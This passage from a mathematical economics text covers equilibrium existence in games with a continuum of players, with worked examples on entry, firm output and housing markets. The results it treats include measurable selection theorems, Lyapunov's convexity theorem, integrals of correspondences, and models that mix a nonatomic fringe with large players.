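Let the payoff be x for players in V and −x for everyone else. Players in V strictly prefer 1 and the others strictly prefer 0, so the only profile of best replies has no integral, and the game has no equilibrium. This happens even though each player has just two actions and does not care what the others do. Ignoring a group of players of measure zero does not help, because V would still be nonmeasurable after we added or removed such a group. There is also no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, since each player who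 chooses the wrong action loses 1. To rule out such games, we have to restrict how payoffs vary from player to player.

### The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem

A measurable selection from a correspondence F on Ω is a measurable function f with f(t) in F(t) for every t. Graf (1982), in *Selected results on measurable selections*, proves the basic theorem, which is due to Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski and, independently, to Castaing. Let Y be a complete separable metric space, such as the real line or the space of vectors with n coordinates. Suppose that

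- F(t) is a nonempty closed subset of Y for every t, and
- for every open subset U of Y, the group of players t for whom F(t) contains a point of U is measurable.

Then F has a measurable selection.

If the sets F(t) are bounded sets of numbers, we can select the smallest element of each. It is below c exactly when F(t) contains a point of the open set of numbers below c, so the selection is measurable. (In finite games, the smallest and largest best replies served as monotone selections.) Sets of vectors may have no smallest element, so Graf's proof narrows each set down to a point:

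1. Cover Y with a sequence of open sets U₁, U₂, … of diameter at most 1.
2. For each t, find the first of these sets that F(t) meets. Let F₁(t) be the part of F(t) inside that set, together with its limit points.
3. Check that F₁ satisfies the two conditions. F₁(t) meets an open set W exactly when, for some n, F(t) meets the overlap of Uₙ and W but none of the sets before Uₙ. The group of such players is measurable, since we obtain it from a sequence of measurable groups by taking unions and complements.
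4. Repeat the procedure on F₁ with sets of diameter at most ½, then on the result with sets of diameter at most ⅓, and so on. For each t, this gives a shrinking sequence of closed sets. Since Y is complete, they have exactly one point in common, and we call it f(t).
5. Check that f is measurable. The point f(t) lies in an open set W exactly when, for some k, the set Fₖ(t) contains a point more than 1/k away from the outside of W, because Fₖ(t) has diameter at most 1/k.

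The proof always takes the first set in a sequence, so it never makes an arbitrary choice for each player, as we did in constructing V.

Sometimes the sets are not closed. The actions that a player strictly prefers to the current one, for example, usually form an open set. For such cases there is a theorem by Aumann, which Bhowmik and Yannelis (2025) state in *Carathéodory-Type Selection and Random Fixed Point Theorems for Discontinuous Correspondences*. It replaces closedness with the requirement that the graph of F be measurable, and it assumes that every subset of a group of measure zero is measurable, as is true of length. (In their version of the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, Bhowmik and Yannelis omit the completeness of Y. Graf cites a result of Saint-Raymond by which the theorem holds for some incomplete spaces but not for all.)

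### The measurable maximum theorem

We now apply the selection theorem to the best replies Tₜ(m), with m held fixed. The measurable maximum theorem needs three conditions:

- **Action sets.** Each Aₜ is nonempty and compact, and for every open set U the group of players whose Aₜ meets U is measurable. If Aₜ is the interval from 0 to wₜ, this means that wₜ is a measurable function of t.
- **Payoffs across players.** For each action x, uₜ(x, m) is a measurable function of t.
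- **Payoffs across actions.** For each player t, uₜ(x, m) is continuous in x.

Under these conditions the highest payoff is a measurable function of t, and some measurable function x(t) belongs to Tₜ(m) for every t. The textbook chapter *Measures and Measurable Functions* gives the theorem for the case in which all players have the same action set. The general case takes five steps:

1. Tₜ(m) is nonempty and compact, as in Berge's theorem.
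2. Choose a sequence of measurable functions a₁(t), a₂(t), … whose values come arbitrarily close to every action in Aₜ. For the interval from 0 to wₜ, we can take the products qwₜ for all rational numbers q from 0 to 1. Graf derives such a sequence in general from the selection theorem.
3. Each payoff uₜ(aₖ(t), m) is measurable in t. The highest payoff vₜ is the least upper bound of this sequence of payoffs, because uₜ is continuous in the action, so vₜ is measurable too.
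4. Let C be a closed set. Tₜ(m) meets C exactly when, for every n, some aₖ(t) lies within 1/n of C and earns within 1/n of vₜ. If it does, compactness gives a limit of such actions that lies in C and earns vₜ. Since n and k run over whole numbers, the group of players for whom Tₜ(m) meets C is measurable. Every open set is the union of a sequence of closed sets, so the same is true of open sets.
5. Tₜ(m) therefore satisfies the conditions of the selection theorem, which gives the function x(t).

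x(t) has a finite integral only if some integrable function bounds its size. This holds automatically if all action sets lie in one bounded set. The following games on the interval from 0 to 1 show what happens when one condition fails.

| Condition that fails | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action sets measurable in t | Players in V can only choose 1, the others only 0 | The only feasible profile has no aggregate |
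| Payoffs measurable in t | Actions 0 and 1; payoff x for players in V, −x for the others | The only profile of best replies has no aggregate |
| Payoffs continuous in the action | Actions from 0 to 1; payoff x below 1 and 0 at x = 1 | No player has a best reply |
| Actions within an integrable bound | Actions from 0 to 1/t for t > 0; payoff x | The best reply 1/t has an infinite integral |

Continuity of payoffs in the action is sufficient but not necessary for choosing best replies measurably. Graf proves a version in which payoffs may jump, as long as every player attains a maximum and payoffs are jointly measurable in the player and the action. This version covers a continuum of firms that each pay a fixed cost to open.

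In applied models, the conditions across players often hold by construction. Jacquot and Wan consider an energy operator that wants to know how French households will divide their flexible electricity use between peak and off-peak hours. The operator knows how the flexible amounts are distributed across households, but not each household's amount. The model labels households by rank, so that household 0.9 has a larger amount than 90 percent of the population. Because the amount rises with the label, the households with more than any given amount form an interval, so the function from labels to amounts is measurable.

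Jacquot and Wan also use the theorem to turn individual gains into a deviation by a group. Suppose that a group of positive measure is not playing best replies to m. By the measurable maximum theorem, we can pick a best reply for each member so that the new actions form a profile. If the players minimise costs that are convex and differentiable in their own action, x* is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

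∫ gₜ · (y(t) − x*(t)) dλ ≥ 0 for every profile y,

where gₜ is player t's marginal cost at x*(t), with the aggregate held fixed. This single inequality replaces a separate condition for each player. Without a measurable selection, a large group might be able to gain even though no profile y violated the inequality.

### Finitely many actions

If all players choose from the same finite list of actions a₁, …, aₙ, we do not need the selection theorem. Let Eⱼ be the group of players for whom aⱼ is a best reply to m, meaning that uₜ(aⱼ, m) ≥ uₜ(aᵢ, m) for every i. Each of these n conditions describes a measurable group, so Eⱼ is measurable. If every player chooses the first best reply on the list, the players who choose aⱼ are those in Eⱼ but in none of the earlier groups, so they also form a measurable group. The aggregate is the sum of the actions, each multiplied by the measure of the group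 that chooses it.

For example, suppose that resident t of a city, with t between 0 and 1, makes x = 0, 1 or 2 trips a day and has the payoff 4tx − x² − mx, where m is the average number of trips. The first trip adds 4t − 1 − m to the payoff and the second adds 4t − 3 − m. If m = 0.5, residents with t above 0.375 make a first trip and those with t above 0.875 also make a second. Half of the residents then make one trip and an eighth make two, so the average best reply is 0.75. For any m from 0 to 1, the average best reply is 1 − m/2, which equals m at the equilibrium m = ⅔.

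### Measurability in t and continuity in m

The measurable maximum theorem shows that for each m there is at least one aggregate of best replies, but not how these aggregates change with m. For that we need payoffs to be jointly continuous in the action and m, so that Berge's theorem gives each player's Tₜ a closed graph. Aumann (1976), in *An Elementary Proof that Integration Preserves Uppersemicontinuity*, likewise separates the two requirements, which are measurability across players at each value of a parameter and a closed graph in the parameter for each player.

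Neither requirement implies the other. In the game where players in V have the payoff x and the others −x, payoffs are continuous in m because they do not depend on it, but they are not measurable in t. Conversely, suppose all players are identical, choose 0 or 1, and have the payoff x if m is at most ½ and −x if m is higher. Payoffs are then measurable in t but jump at m = ½. No player is indifferent, so in equilibrium everyone would make the same choice. But if everyone chooses 1, m is 1 and they all prefer 0, and if everyone chooses 0, m is 0 and they all prefer 1, so the game has no equilibrium.

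Even when both requirements hold, we cannot simply choose a measurable selection x(t, m) for each m and apply Brouwer's theorem to its integral G(m). The choices at different values of m are unrelated, and often no choice makes G continuous. Suppose that everyone decides whether to drive (1) or not (0) and has the payoff x(½ − m), where m is the share who drive. This is the earlier game in which everyone's best reply drops from 1 to 0 at an average of ½, so G does too. G has a fixed point only if the profile we select at m = ½ has exactly half the players driving, and Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that we select such a profile.

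If player t has the payoff x(t − m) instead, each player stops driving at a different value of m. Every player's selection still jumps, but G(m) = 1 − m is continuous and has the fixed point ½. Players' payoffs may not differ in this way, so we look for a fixed point of the correspondence that assigns to m the aggregates of all measurable selections from Tₜ(m). When no player has positive measure, these aggregates form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

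### Selections that are continuous in m as well

In some games we can select from a correspondence other than the best replies and make the selection both measurable in t and continuous in the others' behaviour. Michael's selection theorem gives a continuous selection if the values are closed and convex and the correspondence is lower hemicontinuous, meaning that the set cannot suddenly shrink as we move away from a point. The set of best replies usually does shrink suddenly, as when a driver who is indifferent at m = ½ strictly prefers to stay at home at any higher m. But the set of actions that a player strictly prefers to the current one is typically lower hemicontinuous, since a strict preference still holds after a small change in circumstances.

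Khan and Papageorgiou describe how to get from such a selection to an equilibrium. For each player who can improve, we select an improvement that is continuous in the profile and measurable in t, and we allow all other players any feasible action. The resulting correspondence has a closed graph and convex values, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, a player who could still improve would be playing an action that they strictly prefer to itself, which is impossible. Their own proof needs a topology on the set of players, which defines when players are near each other. They regard this as a drawback because closeness should depend only on the players' characteristics.

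Bhowmik and Yannelis relax the continuity condition. They require that near any point where the set is nonempty, it contains the values of a lower hemicontinuous correspondence, and they add measurability conditions if the players form a continuum. One example is the correspondence that equals [0, 1] at x = 0 and {0} everywhere else. It shrinks suddenly, but the constant function 0 is a continuous selection. They use this theorem to prove that equilibria exist in games with a continuum of players and discontinuous preferences. The method does not help with the identical drivers, because their best replies have no continuous selection and their action set {0, 1} is not convex.

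### Measuring every group of players

We could also avoid the selection problem by giving every group of players a measure. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) does this to answer two objections that Lloyd Shapley raised against Schmeidler's original model. The first is that the interval has, in a sense, more nonmeasurable groups than measurable ones, so payoffs may be undefined outside equilibrium. The second is that, by Lusin's theorem, a measurable profile is continuous outside a suitable group of arbitrarily small measure. Players who are close together therefore tend to choose similar actions, which is hard to reconcile with independent choice.

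The objection about undefined payoffs does not affect the equilibrium test, which only considers deviations by one player from a measurable profile. How much Lusin's theorem matters depends on the labels. If neighbouring players are households with similar energy needs, we would expect them to behave alike. But if the labels are arbitrary, the restriction has no economic meaning.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define λ on all subsets of the population and require only finite additivity, so the measures of finitely many disjoint groups add up, but those of an infinite sequence of disjoint groups may not. They also require that, for every ε > 0, we can divide the population into finitely many groups of measure below ε. Every profile then has an aggregate. On the circle, for example, there is a finitely additive measure that is defined on all subsets, agrees with length and does not change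 when we shift a group. For every n, V has n disjoint shifted copies, so its measure is at most 1/n. Its measure is therefore zero, and under this measure the game in which only players in V prefer 1 has an equilibrium with an aggregate of 0.

The drawback is that other games lose their equilibria. Let the players be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and let λ be a natural density, which gives the even numbers a measure of ½ and every finite set a measure of zero. Player t gets 0 from abstaining and 1/t − m from acting, where m is the share of players who act, measured by λ. If m is positive, only players with t up to 1/m are willing to act. There are finitely many of them, so m would have to be 0. But if m is 0, everyone wants to act, so m would have to be 1. Khan, Qiao, Rath and Sun devised this game, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues analyse a variant.

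Every player's best replies have a closed graph in m, but their aggregate does not, because it is 0 at every positive m and 1 at m = 0. Aumann's theorem rules this out when the measure is countably additive and actions are bounded, but its proof takes limits under the integral sign, which finite additivity does not allow. Khan and colleagues proved that every such game on a given player space has a Nash equilibrium only if the space's measure is countably additive. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) applies finite additivity to mixed strategies rather than to the player space, and finds an equilibrium in every game.

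Approximate equilibria can still exist. In the game with payoff 1/t − m, let players 1 to 99 act and the rest abstain. Then m is 0, and player 100, who has the most to gain from switching, would gain only 0.01. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that there is an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 if payoffs are equicontinuous, meaning that a small enough change in the distribution of actions changes every player's payoffs by at most the same small amount. Their definition of ε-equilibrium allows a group of measure zero to gain more than ε by switching.

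The approximate equilibrium may have to change with ε. In another of their games, player t gets 1/t − m by acting and m − 1/t by abstaining when m is positive, but 1 by acting and 1/t by abstaining when m = 0. If every twentieth player acts, m is 0.05, an actor gains less than 0.1 by abstaining, and only the first few abstainers gain by acting. We can make the actors' gain as small as we like by lowering m, but at m = 0 almost everyone would gain nearly 1 by acting. So no single profile is an ε-equilibrium for every ε.

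## A continuum of players: from the integral of best replies to an equilibrium

A single selection from the best replies to m may have an aggregate other than m, so to find an equilibrium we collect the aggregates of all integrable selections.

The integral of a correspondence is the set of integrals of all its integrable selections. Robert Aumann introduced this definition in 1965. As Debreu explains in *Integration of Correspondences*, it takes the place of the sum of finitely many sets, which contains every sum of one element from each set. For best replies, the definition gives

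Ω(m) = ∫Tₜ(m)dλ = {∫x(t)dλ : x is integrable and x(t) belongs to Tₜ(m) for every t}.

Ω now denotes this correspondence, not the set of players. In the examples, the players are the points of [0, 1], with length as the measure. An aggregate m is the aggregate of an equilibrium exactly when m belongs to Ω(m), just as X is a Wardrop total in a finite game exactly when X belongs to ΣTᵢ(X).

Suppose that each player's only best replies are 0 and 1. Ten players, each with weight 1/10, can produce only the averages 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. In the continuum, the players from 0 to s can choose 1 while the others choose 0, which gives the average s. This works for any s between 0 and 1, so Ω(m) is the whole interval [0, 1].

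### An entry game with two types

Two thirds of the players are of type A and one third are of type B. Each player decides whether to enter a market, and a is the share of all players who enter. The payoff from entering is 1 − 2a for type A, who dislike crowds, and 2a − 1 for type B, who like them. The payoff from staying out is 0.

| Share a who enter | Type A | Type B | Ω(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
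| Below ½ | Enter | Stay out | {2/3} |
| Exactly ½ | Indifferent | Indifferent | [0, 1] |
| Above ½ | Stay out | Enter | {1/3} |

If a is below ½, the best replies produce 2/3, and if a is above ½, they produce 1/3. The only fixed point is therefore a = ½, where everyone is indifferent.

Not every profile of best replies to ½ is an equilibrium. If type A enters and type B stays out, everyone is playing a best reply to ½, but the share who enter is 2/3. Type A players then lose 1/3 by entering and would rather stay out. Rules that treat all players of a type alike can only produce the shares 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so in equilibrium some players of the same type must behave differently. If a fraction α of type A and a fraction β of type B enter, the condition is

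2α/3 + β/3 = ½.

One solution is α = ¾ and β = 0, another is α = β = ½, and a third is α = ¼ and β = 1. All three give the same aggregate but differ in who enters.

### The existence theorem

Schmeidler proved his 1973 theorem for games with finitely many actions in two steps. He used a fixed-point theorem on the infinite-dimensional space of all profiles to find an equilibrium in which players may randomise, then replaced the randomised choices with pure actions that leave the integrals unchanged. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, uses pure actions from the start and looks for the fixed point among the aggregates, which have only finitely many coordinates. This shorter proof also works when actions come from any compact set of vectors.

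The theorem needs the following conditions:

- The measure on the players is nonatomic and countably additive.
- Each player's action set Aₜ is nonempty and compact, the sets vary measurably with t, and they all lie in one bounded set of vectors with n coordinates.
- The payoff uₜ(x, m) is continuous in the action and the aggregate together, and measurable in t.

Under these conditions some profile x* has an aggregate m* to which every player's action is a best reply. The proof has five steps:

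1. Let M be the integral of the action sets, which is the set of all feasible aggregates. It is nonempty because the action sets have a measurable selection. It is also convex and compact, for reasons given below.
2. For each m in M, Ω(m) is a nonempty subset of M, by the measurable maximum theorem.
3. Ω(m) is convex, by Lyapunov's theorem.
4. Ω has a closed graph, because each player's best replies do and integration preserves this property.
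5. By Kakutani's theorem, some m* belongs to Ω(m*). By the definition of the integral, there is a measurable profile x* with x*(t) in Tₜ(m*) for every t and with aggregate m*. This profile is an equilibrium.

If the aggregate is a single number, we can construct x* from m*. Players up to a cutoff s choose their largest best reply to m*, and the others choose their smallest. As s rises from 0 to 1, the aggregate moves continuously from the smallest element of Ω(m*) to the largest, so at some s it equals m*. In the entry game, if the players from 0 to 2/3 are type A, the cutoff is ½, so three quarters of type A enter and no type B players do.

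We can skip this step if only a group of measure zero is indifferent at m*, since all selections then have the same aggregate. For example, in the city where residents make 0, 1 or 2 trips a day, only two residents are indifferent in the equilibrium with an average of ⅔ trips.

### Why the integral is convex

The same cutoff argument proves step 3 when the aggregate is a single number. If the players up to s follow one selection and the rest follow another, the aggregate changes continuously with s, so it takes every value between the aggregates of the two selections.

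A cutoff is not enough when there are two totals. Suppose farmer t owns 2t hectares, so the average farm has one hectare, and each farmer plants all or none of their land. The two totals, the share of farmers who plant and the area planted, are (1, 1) if everyone plants and (0, 0) if nobody does. For the set of possible totals to be convex, it must contain (½, ½), so some group made up of half the farmers must own half the land.

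The half of the farmers with the smallest farms owns ¼ of the land and the half with the largest farms owns ¾, so neither works. We can instead choose a window of farmers from r to r + ½. They own (r + ½)² − r² = r + ¼, which equals ½ when r = ¼. So the farmers from ¼ to ¾ are half of all farmers and own half of the land. With windows of length s, the planted area can be anything from s² to 2s − s². These two curves enclose a closed convex region, which is the set of all possible totals.

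Lyapunov's theorem extends this to any number of totals. *A New Proof of the Lyapunov Convexity Theorem* (Tardella, 1990) states that a nonatomic measure whose values are n-dimensional vectors has a closed and convex range. The measure assigns each group a vector of totals, and the range is the set of these vectors.

Tardella's proof uses the Shapley–Folkman theorem on sums of finitely many sets. By this theorem, every point in the convex hull of the sum (the smallest convex set containing it) is a sum of one point from each set, except that for at most n of the sets the point may come from that set's convex hull instead.

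Suppose we cut the population into many small groups, each of which is either in or out as a whole. The vector of half the population's totals lies in the convex hull of the totals we can reach this way, so we can reach it exactly if we let at most n groups be partly in. If we then put each of those groups wholly in or wholly out, the error is no larger than their combined totals, which shrink as we cut the population more finely. Since the range is closed, it contains this vector.

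The error need not vanish if some players have positive weight. Elton and Hill (1987) prove in *A generalization of Lyapounov's convexity theorem to measures with atoms* that every point of the convex hull of the range is within αn/2 of the range, where α is the mass of the largest atom. For ten players with a weight of 1/10 each, the bound is 0.05. The possible averages are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so points such as 0.25 are exactly 0.05 from the nearest average.

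Debreu uses Lyapunov's theorem to prove in a few lines that the integral of any correspondence is convex. Let f and g be integrable selections with integrals p and q, and let α be between 0 and 1.

1. Assign to each group E the pair μ(E) = (∫f over E, ∫g over E). The empty group gets (0, 0) and the whole population gets (p, q).
2. Check that μ has no atoms. If a group E were an atom, we could split it into two groups of equal size, and one of them would carry all of μ(E). Repeating this would give a sequence of ever smaller groups that all carry μ(E), which is impossible because the integral over a vanishing group vanishes.
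3. By Lyapunov's theorem, some group E has μ(E) = (αp, αq).
4. Let the players in E follow f and the others follow g. The resulting selection has the integral αp + (1 − α)q.

This proves step 3 and the convexity of M.

### Payoffs need not be quasi-concave

In finite games, we assumed quasi-concave payoffs so that each player's best replies would form a convex set. The proof for a continuum of players needs neither this assumption nor convex action sets. It only needs the set of aggregates to be convex, which holds whatever the shape of the individual sets.

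Debreu also proves that, when the sets are compact and their convex hulls have an integral, replacing each set by its convex hull does not change the integral. So if we fill the gaps in the best replies this way, any fixed point we find is the aggregate of an equilibrium of the original game. In the finite market with five firms and a fixed cost, by contrast, filling the gaps gave a fixed point at which every firm produced 1.6, which was not a best reply.

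Consider a continuum of firms that sell at the price 6 − m, where m is average output. Each firm either stays closed at no cost or produces an amount x from 1 to 6 at a cost of 8 + x²/2. An open firm maximizes its profit by producing 6 − m, where its marginal cost equals the price. Its profit is then (6 − m)²/2 − 8, which is positive if m is below 2 and zero if m = 2. So Ω(m) is {6 − m} for m below 2, [0, 4] at m = 2, and {0} for m above 2.

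The equilibrium is m = 2, with half of the firms producing 4 each and the other half producing nothing. If every firm produced 2, the average would be the same, but each firm would sell its 2 units at a price of 4, pay 10 and lose 2. The convex hull of {0, 4} contains 2, but no firm wants to produce that amount, and with a continuum of firms the average can be 2 without any of them doing so.

### Limits of aggregated best replies

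For step 4, suppose that mₖ converges to m, that wₖ belongs to Ω(mₖ), and that wₖ converges to w. We must show that w belongs to Ω(m). Each wₖ is the aggregate of a profile xₖ of best replies to mₖ. The profiles xₖ need not converge for each player, so we cannot simply take limits under the integral sign.

For example, let xₖ(t) be the k-th binary digit of t. Then x₁ is 1 for players above ½ and 0 for players below it, x₂ is 1 on every second quarter of the interval, and each later profile alternates between 0 and 1 on intervals half as long as the previous ones. Half of the players choose 1 in every profile, so the aggregate is always ½. But almost every player switches between 0 and 1 forever, so the sequence of profiles has no pointwise limit.

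With a single total, a short argument avoids the problem. Let l(t) be the smallest limit point of the sequence xₖ(t), meaning the smallest value to which some subsequence converges, and let h(t) be the largest. Since player t's best replies have a closed graph, l(t) and h(t) both belong to Tₜ(m). Fatou's lemma, a standard result on integrals, implies that

∫l(t)dλ ≤ w ≤ ∫h(t)dλ.

Ω(m) is convex and contains both integrals, so it also contains w. In the example with binary digits, l is 0 and h is 1 for almost every player, and ½ lies between their integrals. The stripes have no limit, but the profile in which players up to ½ choose 1 and the rest choose 0 has aggregate ½.

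For several totals, Aumann uses induction on their number. Let D(t) be the set of limit points of xₖ(t), and suppose that w lies outside the integral of D. Since this integral is convex, it lies on one side of some plane through w, and we can choose coordinates so that the first one measures the distance from this plane. Fatou's lemma shows that, along a subsequence, the first coordinate of xₖ(t) converges for almost every player to its smallest limit point. This leaves one fewer total, so by the induction hypothesis w belongs to the integral of D, which is a contradiction.

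Applying the same lemma to the action sets instead of the best replies shows that the set M of feasible aggregates is closed. M is also bounded because all action sets lie in one bounded set, so it is compact, as step 1 requires.

Boundedness matters for the closed graph too. Suppose that in profile k the players up to 1/k choose k and the rest choose 0. The aggregate is always 1, but every player t > 0 eventually chooses 0, so the limiting profile has an aggregate of 0. Aumann's lemma rules this out by requiring a single integrable function that bounds all the profiles.

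### Almost every player and every player

Many authors call a profile an equilibrium if almost every player chooses a best reply, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) adopts this definition, following Schmeidler. In the earlier game where player t gets t − m from driving and 0 from staying at home, the players above ½ drive in equilibrium. If player 0.1 drives too, that player gets −0.4 instead of 0, but m is still ½ and everyone else is still choosing a best reply. The profile is therefore still an equilibrium under this definition, even though player 0.1 would do better by staying at home.

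Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez (2012), in *On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in large generalized games*, require every player, rather than almost every player, to choose a best reply. They point out that the difference is small when payoffs are continuous and action sets are compact. We can give a best reply to m* to each player who is not already choosing one. These players have measure zero, so the aggregate does not change and the other players' actions remain best replies. The new profile is measurable if we take the replacements from a measurable selection of best replies to m*, such as the one the measurable maximum theorem provides.

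The repair fails if an exceptional player has no best reply, for instance because their payoff drops at the action they would otherwise choose. The game may still have an equilibrium in which almost every player chooses a best reply, but it cannot have one in which every player does.

### Payoffs that depend on several statistics

Payoffs often depend on something other than the average action. In some models of monopolistic competition, where many small firms sell differentiated products, consumers search for a low price knowing only a few moments of the price distribution, such as its mean and the mean of the squared prices. In a model by Michael Spence, demand depends on the integral of an increasing function of each firm's output. Rauh (2003), in *Non-cooperative games with a continuum of players*, shows that Rath's proof covers all such cases as long as payoffs depend on a finite number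 of these statistics.

Let s(x) be the list of action x's contributions to the statistics, for instance (x, x²) for the first two moments. The players respond to σ = ∫s(x(t))dλ. We integrate the set of all s(x) with x in Tₜ(σ), instead of Tₜ(σ) itself. The integral is still convex, even though the points (x, x²) lie on a curve, and the other steps work as before.

Rauh looks for a fixed point in a box large enough to contain all feasible statistics, which avoids having to work out which statistics are feasible. If prices lie between 0 and 1, the box for the first two moments also contains the point (0, 1), although no distribution of such prices has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Payoffs must be defined at such points, but none of them can be a fixed point, since every element of the integral comes from an actual profile.

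Suppose, for example, that everyone chooses an arrival time x of 0, 1 or 2 and has the payoff

x(1 − m) + (x − 1)²(½ − v),

where m is the mean arrival time and v is the variance, the mean square minus m². If m were below 1, arriving at 2 would be better than arriving at 0, so nobody would arrive at 0 and the mean would be at least 1. By the same reasoning, m cannot be above 1. With m = 1, arriving at 0 or 2 pays ½ − v and arriving at 1 pays 0. If v were below ½, nobody would arrive at 1 and v would be 1. If v were above ½, everyone would arrive at 1 and v would be 0. In equilibrium v is therefore ½, so a quarter of the players arrive at 0, half at 1 and a quarter at 2. Everyone is indifferent between the three times, and the selection must match two numbers at once.

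The fixed point gives each player's contribution s(x(t)), from which we still have to recover the action. Rauh assumes that at least one statistic rises strictly with the action, so that a player's contribution to it determines the action. If players choose several variables, each variable needs such a statistic. Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez avoid this assumption by requiring only the contributions to be measurable in t. We can then choose any best reply that makes the right contribution. For example, if the only statistic is ∫x²dλ, a player's choice between −1 and 1 does not affect the others.

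With finitely many actions, the share of players who choose each action is also a statistic. Carmona and Podczeck (2013), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with a Measure Space of Players*, show this for three actions. Let s₁(x) be 1 if x is the first action and 0 otherwise, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way for the other two. The integrals of these functions are the three shares. Payoffs may therefore depend on the whole distribution of actions. If actions can instead be any number in an interval, the distribution has infinitely many moments, and Rauh notes that a game on [0, 1] in which payoffs depend on all of them may have no equilibrium.

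The contribution may also depend on who acts, so payoffs can depend on the behaviour of particular groups. Schmeidler used this to derive Nash's theorem for finite games. We replace each of the n players by a group of measure 1/n whose members care about the shares of the other groups that choose each action. In matching pennies, let p be the share of group 1 that chooses 1 and q the share of group 2. Members of group 1 gain 2q − 1 by choosing 1 instead of 0, and members of group 2 gain 1 − 2p. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½. If we read the shares as probabilities, this is Nash's mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin.

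### Adding large players

Many markets have a few large firms and a fringe of small ones. Such a game combines a nonatomic part with atoms, players large enough to affect the aggregate on their own. Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez prove that an equilibrium exists by looking for the small players' aggregate m and the atoms' actions y₁, …, yₖ at the same time. Kakutani's theorem applies to the correspondence that sends

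(m, y₁, …, yₖ) to Ω(m, y) × B₁(m, y₋₁) × … × Bₖ(m, y₋ₖ),

where Ω(m, y) is the integral of the small players' best replies and Bⱼ(m, y₋ⱼ) is the set of atom j's best replies to m and the other atoms' actions. Ω(m, y) is convex by Lyapunov's theorem. For the Bⱼ, nothing averages out the gaps, so each atom must have a convex action set and a payoff that is quasi-concave in its own action. The small players need neither.

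Suppose that a large firm with no costs produces y and a fringe of total measure 1 produces a in total, with all outputs between 0 and 12. The price is 12 − y − a, and a fringe firm that produces x has cost x²/2. A fringe firm takes the price as given and produces until its marginal cost x equals the price. All fringe firms therefore produce the same amount, and a = 12 − y − a, or

a = (12 − y)/2.

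The large firm takes a as given but knows that its own output lowers the price. It maximises y(12 − a − y), so

y = (12 − a)/2.

The solution is y = a = 4. The price is 4, the large firm earns 16, and each fringe firm earns 16 − 8 = 8.

We can also solve for the total X = y + a. The large firm's backward reply is R(X) = 12 − X, and the fringe firms' reply to a fixed aggregate is T(X) = 12 − X. They sum to 24 − 2X, which equals X when X = 8. The two replies have the same formula, but the large firm equates marginal revenue with its marginal cost of zero, while the fringe firms equate price with a marginal cost that rises with output.

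The large firm could do better by moving first. If it expects the fringe to respond to its output y with (12 − y)/2, its profit is y(12 − y)/2, which is highest at y = 6. The fringe then produces 3, the price is 3, and the large firm earns 18. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, since the large firm would rather produce 4.5 with the fringe's output fixed at 3.

The fringe can have non-convex costs. Suppose a fringe firm can stay shut or produce between 1 and 12, and opening costs it 12.5. It opens only if the price p is at least 5, since its profit p²/2 − 12.5 is otherwise negative. In equilibrium the price is 5, the large firm produces 5, and the fringe produces 2 in total. Two fifths of the fringe firms produce 5 each and the others stay shut.

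If the large firm has a fixed cost, the theorem no longer applies, though an equilibrium may still exist. Suppose that opening costs the large firm 12 and the fringe firms nothing. In one equilibrium, the large firm still produces 4 and earns 16 − 12 = 4. In another, it stays shut and the fringe produces 6. The large firm would then earn at most 9 − 12 = −3 by opening.

### An atom that wants to mismatch the crowd

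An equilibrium may not exist if the atom, a large player, has only two actions. Suppose the large player chooses y ∈ {0, 1}, and let m be the share of a continuum of small players who choose 1. Each small player wants to match the large player and gets (2y − 1)x from choosing x ∈ {0, 1}. The large player wants to differ from the majority of small players and gets y(1 − 2m).

If y = 1, all the small players choose 1. Then m = 1, and the large player gets −1 and prefers to switch to 0. If y = 0, all the small players choose 0. Then m = 0, and the large player would gain 1 by switching to 1. So there is no equilibrium, even though the small players satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. At m = ½ the large player is indifferent, but its set of best replies is {0, 1}, and it cannot choose the values between them.

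If the large player can choose any y from 0 to 1, the game has the equilibrium y = m = ½. If a continuum of players with the same payoff replaces the large player, half of them choose 1, as in the two-group version of matching pennies.

Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez apply their theorem to economies with a continuum of traders, in which prices play the role of y. They add artificial atoms that choose the prices and whose payoff is the value of excess demand, so these atoms gain by raising the price of whatever is in excess demand. The atoms satisfy the theorem's conditions because their price vectors form a convex set and their payoffs are linear in prices. The traders' preferences need not be convex. This extends an existence theorem that Aumann proved in 1966 to economies whose assets cannot insure traders against every risk, provided that each trader's trades lie within fixed bounds.

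For example, in a small housing market with half as many houses as buyers, each buyer wants at most one house and values it at 1. Buying at price p gives a payoff of 1 − p. An auctioneer chooses p between 0 and 2 and gets p(m − ½), where m is the share of buyers who buy. If more than half the buyers wanted a house, the auctioneer would set p = 2 and nobody would buy. If fewer than half did, the auctioneer would set p = 0 and everyone would buy. In equilibrium m = ½ and p = 1, so all buyers are indifferent and half of them get a house. If the auctioneer could choose only between the prices 0 and 2, there would be no equilibrium, for the same reason as in the game with the crowd.

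Balder (2002), in *A Unifying Pair of Cournot–Nash Equilibrium Existence Results*, gives a more general theorem by dividing the players into those with convex action sets and those without. Players without convex action sets must belong to the nonatomic part of the population and can affect payoffs only through finitely many statistics. The group with convex action sets can contain both atoms and small players, and payoffs may depend on its whole profile of actions. Finite games are the case in which everyone belongs to this group. Carmona and Podczeck extend Balder's theorem to some games with discontinuous payoffs and use it to prove that an optimal income tax exists in several models with a continuum of taxpayers.

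## When payoffs depend on the whole distribution of actions

A shop that can charge any price from 0 to 1 may lose customers to every cheaper rival. Its profit then depends on the share of shops that charge less, and there is one such share for every price. If prices came in whole cents, a finite list of shares would describe the distribution of prices and Rath's theorem would apply, as in the previous section, but with a continuum of prices the list is infinite.

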